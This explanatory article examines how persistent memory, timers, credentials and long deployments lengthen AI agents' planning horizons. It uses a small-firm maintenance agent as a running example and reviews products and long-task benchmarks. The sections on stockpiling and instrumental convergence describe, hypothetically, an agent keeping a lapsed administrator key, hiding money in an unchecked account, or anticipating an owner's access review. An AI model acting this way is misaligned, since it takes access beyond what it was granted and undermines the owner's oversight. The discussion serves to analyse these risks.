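# How persistent memory and long-running deployments lengthen AI agents' planning horizons

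## What is an agent's planning horizon?

An agent's planning horizon is how far into the future it considers the consequences of its actions when choosing what to do. A chess program that searches four moves ahead doesn't account for a loss on the sixth, while a family saving for a new roof has a planning horizon of years. Planning horizons used to matter little in practice for AI agents built on language models, because these agents lost whatever they had gathered when a task ended, so nothing they did could help them later. Many products from 2024 to 2026 keep notes between tasks, start on a schedule and stay in service for months. An action such an agent takes today can make its own work easier or harder next month, so it matters whether the agent considers those later effects when it chooses.

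### Agents, sessions and training episodes

A language model takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program runs it in a loop. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and appends the result, and the model reads the longer text and writes the next command. The model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the limited stretch of text it processes at once. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting state, describes the window as working memory that vanishes at the end of the call.

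A session is one continuous transcript of messages and tool calls. An agent without memory begins each session with only its instructions and the new request. Ding and colleagues point out that this simplifies safety, because earlier sessions have no influence and the designer has little to check beyond whether the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorized.

Persistent state removes that convenience. It includes everything that outlasts a session and can shape later action: notes, task lists, files, permissions, credentials and scheduled jobs. An always-on agent carries this state across many sessions and can act without a new request. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes a cycle for developers in which an event wakes the agent, and the agent does its work, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. Despite the name, the agent is asleep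 most of the time. Ding and colleagues likewise count an agent that runs once a day on saved state as always-on, but not one that runs without pause and wipes its state between requests.

A training episode takes place before anyone deploys the model. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The training episode is the stretch of activity that ends with the model getting its score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents it as a sequence of states, actions and rewards that stops after some time T. Anything that would have happened after T does not affect the score.

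### How theory measures looking ahead

Reinforcement learning theory gives the planning horizon an exact form. An agent that receives a reward R at each step values its future as a single sum, the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces a reward's weight with each step of delay. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A reward that comes ten steps after the next one keeps about 35% of its weight at γ = 0.9 and about 90% at γ = 0.99. For this reason, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, use "discount factor" and "planning horizon" interchangeably. They note that planning algorithms often convert one into the other as 1/(1−γ), which gives 10 steps for 0.9 and 100 steps for 0.99. *AIXIjs* (2017) defines the horizon more strictly as the smallest number of steps that covers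 all but a chosen share of the available return. For γ = 0.99 and a share of 5%, this gives 299 steps. Because rewards lose weight gradually, any single number for the horizon depends on the chosen cut-off.

Lengthening an agent's horizon can change its choice and then change it back. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent stands at a fork where the right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. With discount factor γ, the branch is worth 50γ − 50γ². This value is close to zero for a very short-sighted agent, rises to 12.5 at γ = 0.5, and falls back towards zero as γ approaches 1, because the later loss then counts almost as much as the gain. The agent turns left when it is very short-sighted, right when it looks moderately far ahead, and left again when it looks further still.

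Jiang and colleagues also distinguish the planning horizon from the evaluation horizon, the period over which someone judges the results, and the two can differ. In 1,000 small random decision problems, they fixed the evaluation discount factor at 0.99 and let the planner use a lower one, which shortens its planning horizon. Planners that had to estimate how their world worked from little data could do better with a shorter horizon, because errors in their estimates compound as they look further ahead. With more data, longer horizons tended to do better.

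Unlike those planners, a deployed language model has no setting for its horizon, so an observer has to infer it from what the model does. The horizon also depends on the model's surroundings. A model that would otherwise start afresh each morning may act on a deadline three weeks away if it sees the deadline in a task list. The effective planning horizon is therefore the one shown by the whole deployed system, including its model, memory, timers and tools, regardless of the length of the model's training episodes.

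*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026), for example, defines "planning horizon" differently, as the number of steps an agent plans before it starts to execute them. An agent that decides one step at a time but picks each step for its effect next month has a short horizon in that sense and a long one in the sense used here. The reverse is true of an agent that makes a forty-step plan for a job that ends within the hour.

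### An agent that looks after a small firm's software

Imagine a twelve-person firm that rents out camping equipment through its website. An agent maintains the firm's software by repairing faults, installing updates and checking the backups. The firm gives it a computing budget of $300 a month, which has to cover the model's running costs and any machines the agent rents for testing.

**(a) Without memory.** The owner opens a session, describes a fault in the invoices and gives the agent a password that expires that evening. The agent repairs the fault and the session ends. Three weeks later, an update to the tax rates breaks the invoices in the same way, and the agent has to look for the cause from scratch. In the first session, it could have spent about $5 of computing on a reusable test, a short program that checks the invoices after every change. The test would have stayed in the firm's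 code, so an agent without memory can still pass something from one session to another. But the agent had no record of the invoices breaking repeatedly, so it had only a general reason to spend the $5.

**(b) With notes.** The firm adds a file that the agent reads at the start of every session and updates at the end. The file records that tax updates have broken the invoices twice, that another update is due on the first of the month, and that moving the database in the last week will cost about $120. The test is now clearly worthwhile, and the agent also has a reason to set aside $120 of the budget for the move.

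**(c) As a standing deployment.** A timer starts the agent at two every morning, and an alert starts it whenever a page on the website fails. The agent has its own account with the hosting company. The firm gives that account an administrator key for the database move, and the key still works afterward.

Products with these features are on the market or in preview. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* announces agents that run on a schedule, with a vault for environment variables (stored settings, which often include access keys). International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App* describes a research preview for professionals and small-business owners in which the agent works on its own cloud computer, uses memory from earlier conversations and asks permission before making a payment.

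All three versions of the firm's agent could use the same model. Without memory, little beyond the evening affects the agent's choices. With the notes, it can also consider the end of the month, and the standing deployment gives it more occasions to act on what the notes contain. The effective planning horizon can grow in this way without further training, though this is not guaranteed.

### Four lengths that are easy to confuse

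Suppose the firm's agent has been in service for fourteen months. Four different lengths then describe it, and only the planning horizon concerns foresight.

| Length | What it measures | For the firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training episode | The stretch of activity at whose end training scores the model | Perhaps forty minutes |
| Task time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time | Perhaps five hours |
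| Deployment | How long the agent and its state stay in service | Fourteen months so far |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead the consequences lie that influence its choice now | Unknown until someone tests it |

The task time horizon causes the most confusion because of its name. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, devised the measure, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of its tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. For GPT-5, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

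According to METR, an agent's time horizon is not how long it can act on its own, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's (2026) note on the measure's limits gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Nor do equal ratios on the scale necessarily mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found the tenfold step from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's November update has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

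Testing models on longer tasks measures their ability better, but it does not measure their foresight. A model could complete a sixteen-hour programming task and give no weight to anything after it. A much weaker model would take some account of next month if it had a calendar and a standing instruction to keep a tenth of the budget in reserve. Running for a year is also different from doing a year-long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and the same applies to unrelated nightly repairs.

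Deployment length is also a poor guide to working time. Cloudflare's developer documentation, *Long-running agents*, describes agents meant to last days, weeks or months as "durable identities, not always-on processes". If the firm's agent wakes for five minutes each night, it is active for about 35 hours over fourteen months.

The training episode determines when the model is scored, but it does not by itself determine how far ahead the trained model will look, just as the evaluation horizon in Jiang and colleagues' work did not determine the planner's. Training can also push a model to care about a period longer than the nominal episode, and that whole period is called the incentivized episode.

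### Preparation, reserves and stockpiling

The test, the unspent $120 and the leftover key will all be useful later, but they deserve different reactions. Writing the test is an ordinary preparatory action, meaning one whose benefit comes in a later step or session. Competent maintenance involves many such actions. The $120 is a reserve that the firm granted for the month's maintenance, which includes the database move, and the owner can see the balance.

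Stockpiling means acquiring or keeping more money, computing power, access or data than the current task needs, for possible later use. An agent that keeps the administrator key after the move is stockpiling if it does so because the key might be useful later, but from the outside this looks the same as having forgotten about the key. Ding and colleagues mention stored credentials that grant access long after the user meant them to lapse, which can happen without any plan.

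Whether unspent money is a reserve or a stockpile depends on the task. The same $120 would look like a stockpile if the agent put off urgent repairs to let its balance grow, or moved the money into an account that the firm does not check.

One reason to expect stockpiling is instrumental convergence, the thesis that many different final goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. An administrator key would help the firm's agent whether its aim were fewer faults, faster pages or lower bills. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who writes about large-scale power-seeking by AI systems, argues that an agent must care about outcomes far enough away that it can first get the extra power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes left to finish a coding task might benefit in principle from breaking into more computers, but it might not have the time.

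Carlsmith also thinks that people rely on the thesis too loosely. An agent may have some incentive to seize a resource and a stronger one to leave it alone. Its choice depends on how the best plan that involves the seizure compares with the best plan that does not, given the chance of failure, how bad failure would be, and how much the agent objects to the means. Carlsmith is writing about takeovers, which are far more serious than a spare key, but the same comparison applies.

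### A claim in three steps

The case for concern about persistent agents is that persistence links sessions, which puts later benefits within an agent's reach and so makes preparation and stockpiling more worthwhile. Each step in this argument is plausible, but any of them can fail.

Persistence links sessions only if a later session uses what an earlier one left. Ding and colleagues describe state that the agent writes but never reads as inert. The firm's notes might grow to eighty pages, for example, and the agent might overlook the line about tax updates in the middle. A restart can also break the link. On Cloudflare's platform, saved schedules survive a restart, but timers that exist only in a running program's memory do not.

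An agent with well-kept notes still can't get a later benefit if the benefit lapses first. It can't use unspent budget if the firm cancels the balance at the end of each month, or a key once the firm has revoked it. The agent also has to work out how to get the benefit. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), every model gave fewer correct answers when predicting its next three actions than when predicting only the next one. The models were better at using feedback than at respecting constraints that become relevant only later. They included the ageing Gemini 2.5 series, so the scores themselves are weak evidence about current systems.

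Finally, even a reachable benefit may not be worth the effort. A test for a page that the firm will delete next week is wasted money. If the owner reviews access rights every quarter, keeping the key could end the agent's deployment, and an agent that looks far enough ahead to see a use for the key may also foresee the review. The agent has to weigh the gains against the losses, and the result can differ for a test, a reserve and a key.

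Even if all three steps hold, they establish only what would be worth doing, not what an agent does. According to *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), agents that choose each action by how good it looks at the time make early commitments they cannot undo, and can end up arbitrarily far from the best result. Such an agent would skip worthwhile preparation. An agent may also prepare without planning ahead. Programmers routinely write tests, and a model trained on their work may do the same without taking next month into account, so a test in the firm's code is weak evidence of a long planning horizon.

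## What do current agents carry over between sessions?

Current agents carry over notes, task lists, files, schedules and access rights. They can store all of this outside the model, in which case the model itself is the same at the start of every session. Whether one session's work can help the next then depends on what the surrounding software saves, what it reloads and when it restarts the agent.

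Anthropic's guide to always-on agents divides this software into an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The loop in which the model issues commands and reads the results is the same as in other agents.

### One cycle, from waking to sleeping

Anthropic recommends an event inbox, a durable list to which every source adds its events and from which a worker program takes them. The list is usually a database table. Suppose the camping firm's two o'clock timer goes off just as an alert reports a failed checkout page. Without an inbox, the timer and the alert would each start the agent directly. The two runs might compete, perhaps by editing the same file, and a crash could permanently lose one of the events. The inbox also tracks each event's status and can drop duplicates, so five alerts about one page need not start five repairs.

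Timers put events in the inbox at set times. Other events come from background jobs or from webhooks, which are automatic messages that one program sends another when something happens. Cloudflare lists wake-ups scheduled anywhere from minutes to months ahead.

When an event arrives, Cloudflare's platform wakes the agent, loads its state from a database and passes it the event. The model works from its instructions, the event and any notes the software has placed in its context window, because the model itself retains nothing from earlier sessions.

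The agent then works within its permissions, which often depend on credentials. Developers increasingly keep these where the model can't read them. Tech Times' *Claude Managed Agents Add Cron Schedules and Credential Vaults* (2026) dates Anthropic's credential vault to 9 June 2026 and reports that agents never see the keys in plain text. With such a vault, the camping firm's agent could not copy the administrator key into its notes, but it could use the key for as long as the key stayed in the vault and the hosting company accepted it.

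Before the run ends, the agent saves a record of what happened and sends its work to the user through the outbox, perhaps as a message to read at breakfast. Anything the run doesn't save is lost. A crash or software update can also interrupt a run at any point. Cloudflare's platform keeps the agent's checkpoints when this happens, but not half-finished downloads.

The platform puts an agent to sleep after about two minutes without work, and the agent uses no computing power until the next event. Cloudflare calculates that if 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 are running at any moment. Long tasks are also getting cheaper. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 40% less on typical work. Both companies are promoting services they sell, but their figures help explain why a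 customer might leave an agent in service for months.

An agent that runs on a schedule can still start each session with no memory of the last. *The Agentic Runtime*, an article about Anthropic's hosted agents, describes "routines" for the company's coding agent. A routine combines a prompt, a code repository and a trigger, and each time the trigger fires, a full session starts in a fresh computing environment. If a nightly routine keeps no notes, only its changes to the code carry over to the next night.

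### What happens when the context window fills up

A single run can exceed the context window. In *Long-running Agents*, Addy Osmani points out that even a window of a million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) fills up, and that a model's performance declines well before then. The software therefore has to free up space in the window, regardless of how long the agent stays competent.

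The crudest way to fit a long session into a model's context window is to cut off the oldest text. Compaction replaces that text with a summary, and the agent continues from there. OpenAI performs compaction on its own servers for developers who use its models. VentureBeat's *OpenAI upgrades its Responses API to support agent skills* reports that an agent built by the e-commerce company Triple Whale got through a session of 5 million tokens and 150 tool calls without losing accuracy. This early data from one customer suggests that compaction can keep a long session usable, but it doesn't show which details the summaries dropped.

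Without those details, an agent may be unable to prepare for future events. Suppose the camping firm's notes say that the next tax update is due on the first of the month, and a summary shortens this to "tax updates sometimes break the invoices". The summary is true and might pass a general test of recall, but it no longer gives the agent a reason to act this week. Ding and colleagues warn that summaries can drop the precise date or identifier that a later action needs.

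Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) distinguishes the session from the context window. As *The Agentic Runtime* explains, a log outside the window stores every event, and the software can only add to it. The program that runs the model can fetch earlier events from the log, so compaction no longer destroys them. In Anthropic's first design, the log shared a computing environment with everything else, so a failure there wiped out the session. Now the log survives such a failure, and the software can replace the environment.

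In *Project Think*, Pai and Reznykova announce a similar Cloudflare offering, which saves sessions and supports both compaction and full-text search. The agent can use search to recover details lost in compaction, but something still has to prompt it to search.

A model's behavior can change as a session nears its end. According to *The Agentic Runtime*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early when it was close to its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that gave it a clean context window. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this habit, so the resets became useless. Software that helps one model work usefully for longer can therefore have no benefit for the next.

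### How a memory is written, found and lost

Compaction helps an agent continue its current session. To carry memory into later sessions, a system must decide what to keep, and ChatGPT has done this in two ways. OpenAI's *Dreaming* reports that the first, called saved memories, wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore in July. It missed much of what users mentioned in passing.

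The second method, which OpenAI calls dreaming, runs in the background and combines information from many past conversations into a picture of the user. At first it supplemented the saved notes, because it wasn't good enough to replace them. OpenAI has since built a new memory system on it, with a summary page where users can read and correct the highlights. Anthropic has a feature with the same name, in research preview, for the agents it hosts.

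A background process can also revise notes as time passes. A note that someone is going to Singapore in July is out of date by August, and an assistant still using it will recommend restaurants in the wrong country. In OpenAI's example, a process called dreaming rewrites the note to say that the trip took place in July 2026. An agent with longer-term duties needs these updates even more, because without them it may prepare for a deadline that has passed.

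Stored notes then have to reach the model at the right moment. Software can search them for matching words or similar meaning, but either method can return the wrong notes. Ding and colleagues describe a months-old summary that overrides newer evidence because it matches the search better. Irrelevant notes can also crowd current information out of the context window.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives scores from OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory in 2025 and 2026. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, adherence to preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and long-term accuracy from 52.2% to 75.1%. Despite these large gains, the newer system still failed about one in six tests of factual recall. The tests cover only whether ChatGPT uses what a user has told it.

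### The kinds of persistent state

Agents carry over more than memory in the everyday sense. Ding and colleagues define an always-on agent as one whose behaviour depends on state accumulated earlier, beyond the current prompt or task. Their examples include a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks and a customer-support agent that carries one case through many sessions and several human operators. An agent need not run continuously to fit this definition, as long as a stored record can shape or even authorize its later actions.

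Their definition is wider than Anthropic's, which also requires an agent to act without direct supervision. A support agent that remembers a case but only replies to messages meets their definition but not Anthropic's. The difference matters for foresight because an agent that can only reply can't act before a deadline unless somebody writes to it in time.

The survey's taxonomy includes four kinds of memory familiar from psychology and older computer models of the mind: records of events, facts, preferences and skills. It also includes records that control what an agent does. The table applies the main kinds to the camping firm.

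| Kind of state | At the camping firm | What it gives a later session |
|---|---|---|
| Records of events | "The May tax update broke the invoices" | Information |
| Facts | The website's bookings go back four years | Information |
| Preferences | The owner wants no changes on Saturdays | A default for later choices |
| Skills | A tested procedure for restoring a backup | A quicker way to do a job |
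| Task list | "Move the database before the 30th" | A commitment |
| Triggers | The nightly timer and the page alert | An opportunity to act |
| Tools and credentials | The administrator key | An asset |
| Permissions | Approval to spend $120 on the move | Authority |
| Shared state | Notes that a bookkeeping agent also reads | Influence on another agent |
| Records of origin | A log of who wrote each note, and when | A way to check the notes |
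| Outside commitments | A test machine rented until Friday | An obligation to a third party |

Notes record what happened and what is coming, but they don't enable the agent to act. Timers start the agent at set times so that it can. If the nightly timer stopped, the agent might miss the tax update despite having perfect notes about it. Keys and files such as the reusable invoice test are assets because they let the agent do things it otherwise couldn't, and the test saves work every time the agent runs it.

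A task list, by contrast, lets one session give instructions to another. Suppose the agent writes "rehearse the database move on the 20th" and a timer wakes it on that day. The model that reads the entry can follow it without working out why a rehearsal is worthwhile. The foresight may have come from an earlier session, or from the owner if the owner wrote the entry.

The kinds also depend on one another. The agent can carry out the move only if it has the entry in the task list, a wake-up before the 30th, a working key and the owner's approval. So adding a single feature can affect an agent's planning horizon a lot or hardly at all, depending on what the deployment already has.

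A typical agent doesn't firmly separate these kinds of memory. Ding and colleagues note that a lesson about how to do a job can silently overwrite a fact. They also ask whether each stored item is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment that the agent should carry out. A line such as "renew the certificate in March" might record somebody's suggestion or give an order, and a model that reads it in February has to guess which.

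Outside commitments can outlast the agent's records. If someone wipes the firm's notes on Wednesday, the firm still pays for the test machine until Friday, and later sessions have no record of what the machine is for. Ding and colleagues therefore count such commitments among the agent's responsibilities, although they are not memories.

### What works without retraining

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its responses. Every kind of state in the table can work with the weights fixed. Notes, preferences and task lists enter the context window as text, while timers, keys and permissions belong to other software. An agent can therefore adapt without retraining, by accumulating and reusing experience, which Ding and colleagues list among the main attractions of persistence. Because this state is stored outside the weights, the firm could also replace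 the model overnight with a newer one, which would take over the notes, the key and the obligations.

Agents can also carry over new skills by saving them as files. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes Skills, reusable instructions that Google's Gemini model can apply when relevant. Pai and Reznykova go further and offer agents that write their own tools while running. An agent that saves such a tool can use it in later sessions, so it gains an ability without any change to its model.

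The survey covers methods for storing experience in a model's weights, but a claim that a product "learns" doesn't show that it uses them. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page for its Dots agents, describes them as learning continuously from feedback and picking up a user's preferences and way of thinking. A well-maintained file of preferences could produce the same behaviour.

User data can also affect the weights of later models if a company trains on it. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default and that people on personal plans can opt out. Any effect from training is indirect and may not appear until a new model is released months later, whereas a saved note can change what the agent does the next day.

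Training still affects how well a model uses the notes it finds. Anthropic attributes the revival of always-on agents partly to recent models, which it says are more reliable at inferring what users intend and checking with them when needed. The notes carry over without retraining, but two models may draw different conclusions from the same notes.

### From saved memories to standing agents

Two lines of product development led to the agents of late 2026. One gave chatbots a memory, beginning with ChatGPT's saved memories in April 2024 and the first version of dreaming a year later. The other gave them a computer to work on. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (July 2025) presented a system that could use its own computer to complete whole tasks, such as planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients.

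The two lines of development converged in 2026. Anthropic launched its hosting service for long-running agents on 8 April and added the routines for its coding agent six days later. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), published on 22 April, announced agents that a team can share and improve over time. These agents run in the cloud, so they can keep working after the team has stopped for the day.

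Coding tools adopted memory at different speeds. A reviewer at MacStories compared starting a new thread in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to *Groundhog Day*, because the user has to explain everything again. The reviewer welcomed Computer History, an optional OpenAI feature, as a way to carry context over automatically, but noted that users would have to trust OpenAI with the information.

OpenAI launched Dots on 29 September. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* promotes them as "always-on agents built to handle everything", but The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* mentions that they stumbled a few times in the live demonstration. Each has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 applications. A user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack, a workplace messaging service, because the context carries over. Dots can also sign in to websites with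 saved passwords that the model never sees.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes agents that "take on ongoing responsibility" for goals that the user sets. The Indian Express adds that a Dot with no assigned task does research in the background through the connected applications. In that mode it can only read, so it can't send messages, change anything in an application or operate the browser. The agent gathers information for work that nobody has yet requested, but because OpenAI designed the product to do this, the behavior isn't evidence that the model itself chose to prepare.

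Meta's Muse agent, released shortly before Dots, has a similar design. According to Shivam, it runs on a dedicated virtual machine (a simulated computer in a data centre), keeps running after the user closes the app, and remembers details about the user for later tasks. It can ask the user for decisions and approvals. Users choose which applications it may access, and a separate Meta system called Sentinel monitors its behaviour.

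A saved login may also stop being useful if the site blocks the agent. Muse could no longer use a saved Amazon login after Amazon blocked it from the marketplace. Amazon called Muse an unauthorised agent and objected to how it identified itself and handled customers' credentials. Meta disputed the security concerns and said that Muse can't see passwords or payment details.

Google's Gemini Spark works across Gmail, Docs and Sheets and keeps running when the user's device is off. Shivam reports that it can maintain documents and calendars under ongoing instructions, and that Google has it ask for confirmation before it spends money or sends email. Unlike a single request for a spreadsheet, an ongoing instruction has no end date, so the agent has a reason to leave the spreadsheet in a state that next week's run can easily extend.

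The descriptions of all three products come largely from the companies that sell them, and they cover what the agents can keep and do but not how far ahead the agents plan.

### How long state lasts and what users can delete

The most detailed account of deletion is Rojas (2026), *One tap deletes a chatbot conversation*, which goes through OpenAI's published answers to questions about ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT keeps conversations separately from what it has learned from them, so deleting a conversation doesn't necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

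ChatGPT's option to delete and turn off memory removes the memory summary but leaves past conversations in place. If the user turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those conversations. To remove a piece of information completely, a user has to delete it everywhere it occurs, including archived chats, files and the summary, and disconnect any application that contains it. Even then, OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

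Retention terms differ for organizations. For OpenAI's workspace agents, Slack's *ChatGPT Agents* lists a retention period of at least 90 days, controlled by the customer's administrators. OpenAI removes deleted conversations from its systems within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. An organization may therefore still hold information that an employee thinks the agent has forgotten.

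Public descriptions of the newer standing agents cover permissions in more detail than data retention. Shivam's comparison of Dots, Muse and Spark covers approvals and access but gives no retention periods. Business Standard reports that Dots need explicit consent before they permanently delete data or change a password. That rule doesn't determine how long OpenAI keeps the agent's own records.

Deleting memories is also only part of retiring an agent. If the owner of the camping firm erased the notes file, the timer would still start the agent at two every morning, the administrator key would still work, and a copy of the notes might survive in a summary or a session log. The agent could still carry out the database move but would no longer have its reasons for it. To end the link between sessions, the owner would also have to cancel the timer and the alert, revoke the key, and clear the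 task list and any copies of the notes.

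## How long can agents keep to one goal?

Current agents can finish some software tasks that would take a skilled person days, but there is much weaker evidence that they can pursue a loosely defined goal for weeks. A long deployment gives an agent a long planning horizon only if the agent keeps to its goal. The camping firm's agent might set aside $120 on the 3rd of the month for the database move on the 28th. If by the 15th it has forgotten what the money is for, or has begun to treat a low hosting bill as its main goal, the reserve won't help the move.

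*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, calls an agent coherent if its actions stay consistent with a single, developing understanding of the goal and the plan for reaching it. An agent can lose coherence through goal drift, a gradual departure from its assigned goal. It can also lose coherence while keeping the right goal, by forgetting a commitment or declaring a half-finished job done.

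Even a small daily chance of going off course adds up over a month. If an agent has a 99% chance of staying on course each day and nobody corrects its lapses, its chance of getting through 28 days without one is 0.99²⁸, or about 75%. At 95% a day, the chance falls to 24%. This calculation treats lapses as independent, which real ones aren't. A test or an attentive owner can also catch a lapse before it spreads, so how long an agent can keep to its goal depends partly on what corrects it.

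### The longest tasks agents can finish

METR's task time horizon is the best-known measure of ability on long tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 4 minutes, OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally.

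The interval is wide because METR has to place a model between tasks it can solve and tasks it can't. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few that could show its upper limit. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January version of the suite take people eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

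Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's further update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the claim that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The figure is third-hand and has no uncertainty interval, so it gives only the rough scale.

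Some evidence supports using human time to measure the difficulty of longer tasks. Fithian found that, beyond about half an hour, a task's difficulty for AI systems rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. But a model's success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so users can't tell from a model's horizon which tasks it will fail.

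### What the task suite leaves out

METR's long tasks do test some coherence. Its typical example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that succeeds has kept to one goal through many steps.

The tasks are still tidier than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites four differences from METR's own list. A program can score every task automatically, no task involves other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake has severe consequences in few of them. All four matter for a standing agent. The camping firm's agent has to make $300 last a month, may share notes with a bookkeeping agent, and could lose four years of bookings through one wrong command. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop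 substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

OpenAI's internal figures also suggest a gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents that may have a week-long horizon on METR's suite therefore still failed most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks.

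Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in real research. For an 80% success rate, he estimates that they overstate it by factors of 33 and 41 compared with data from OpenAI and Google. He attributes this to the chart's use of tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed. The company data may not be representative either, because employees choose which tasks to give the agents. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. If they gave harder tasks to better agents, the success rates understate the progress.

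### An 11-day port

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In July 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, published an account of using AI agents to port it to the programming language Rust in 11 days.

Porting a program suits agents unusually well because the new program has to do what the old one already does. An agent can run both versions on the same input and compare the results, so it may catch a mistake within a day of making it. The next session can also work from the list of parts not yet ported. The agent needs to know what remains, but it seldom has to judge early on what will matter more than a week later.

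Eleven days of work on a port is also different from a single task with an 11-day horizon, because agents can do some of the parts in parallel, although the parts have to fit together at the end. Much of the growth in agents' working time comes from running agents in parallel. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, agents at OpenAI now work 5.7 eight-hour days for every day a researcher works, up from 0.5. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once.

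### Running a business and improving a record

Simulated businesses test whether an agent can keep a simple operation going without a finished product to copy. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The models had to order stock, set prices and collect the takings. Each decision was easy, but a full run could use more than 20 million tokens. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one human participant. In its worst run it finished with $476, less than it started with.

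Every model had runs that collapsed. In some, the model misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order, and in others it fell into a loop of irrelevant messages from which it rarely recovered. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these collapses and when the context window filled up, so lack of space doesn't seem to have caused them.

Newer models do much better. *Vending-Bench 2*, also from Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year and again starts with $500. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had averaged a final balance of about $4,967 and Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,018. These balances are good evidence that a model can sustain a profitable routine through a very long run. However, frequent feedback helps the model, since poor prices soon show up in the sales figures. An average can also hide a few disastrous runs, which matter because the owner of a real shop gets only one run.

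Progress is harder to sustain when each improvement requires a new idea. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that each further 1% reduction took people about 16 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $2,500. METR then let six AI models continue from a highly optimized version, spending up to $10,000 per run.

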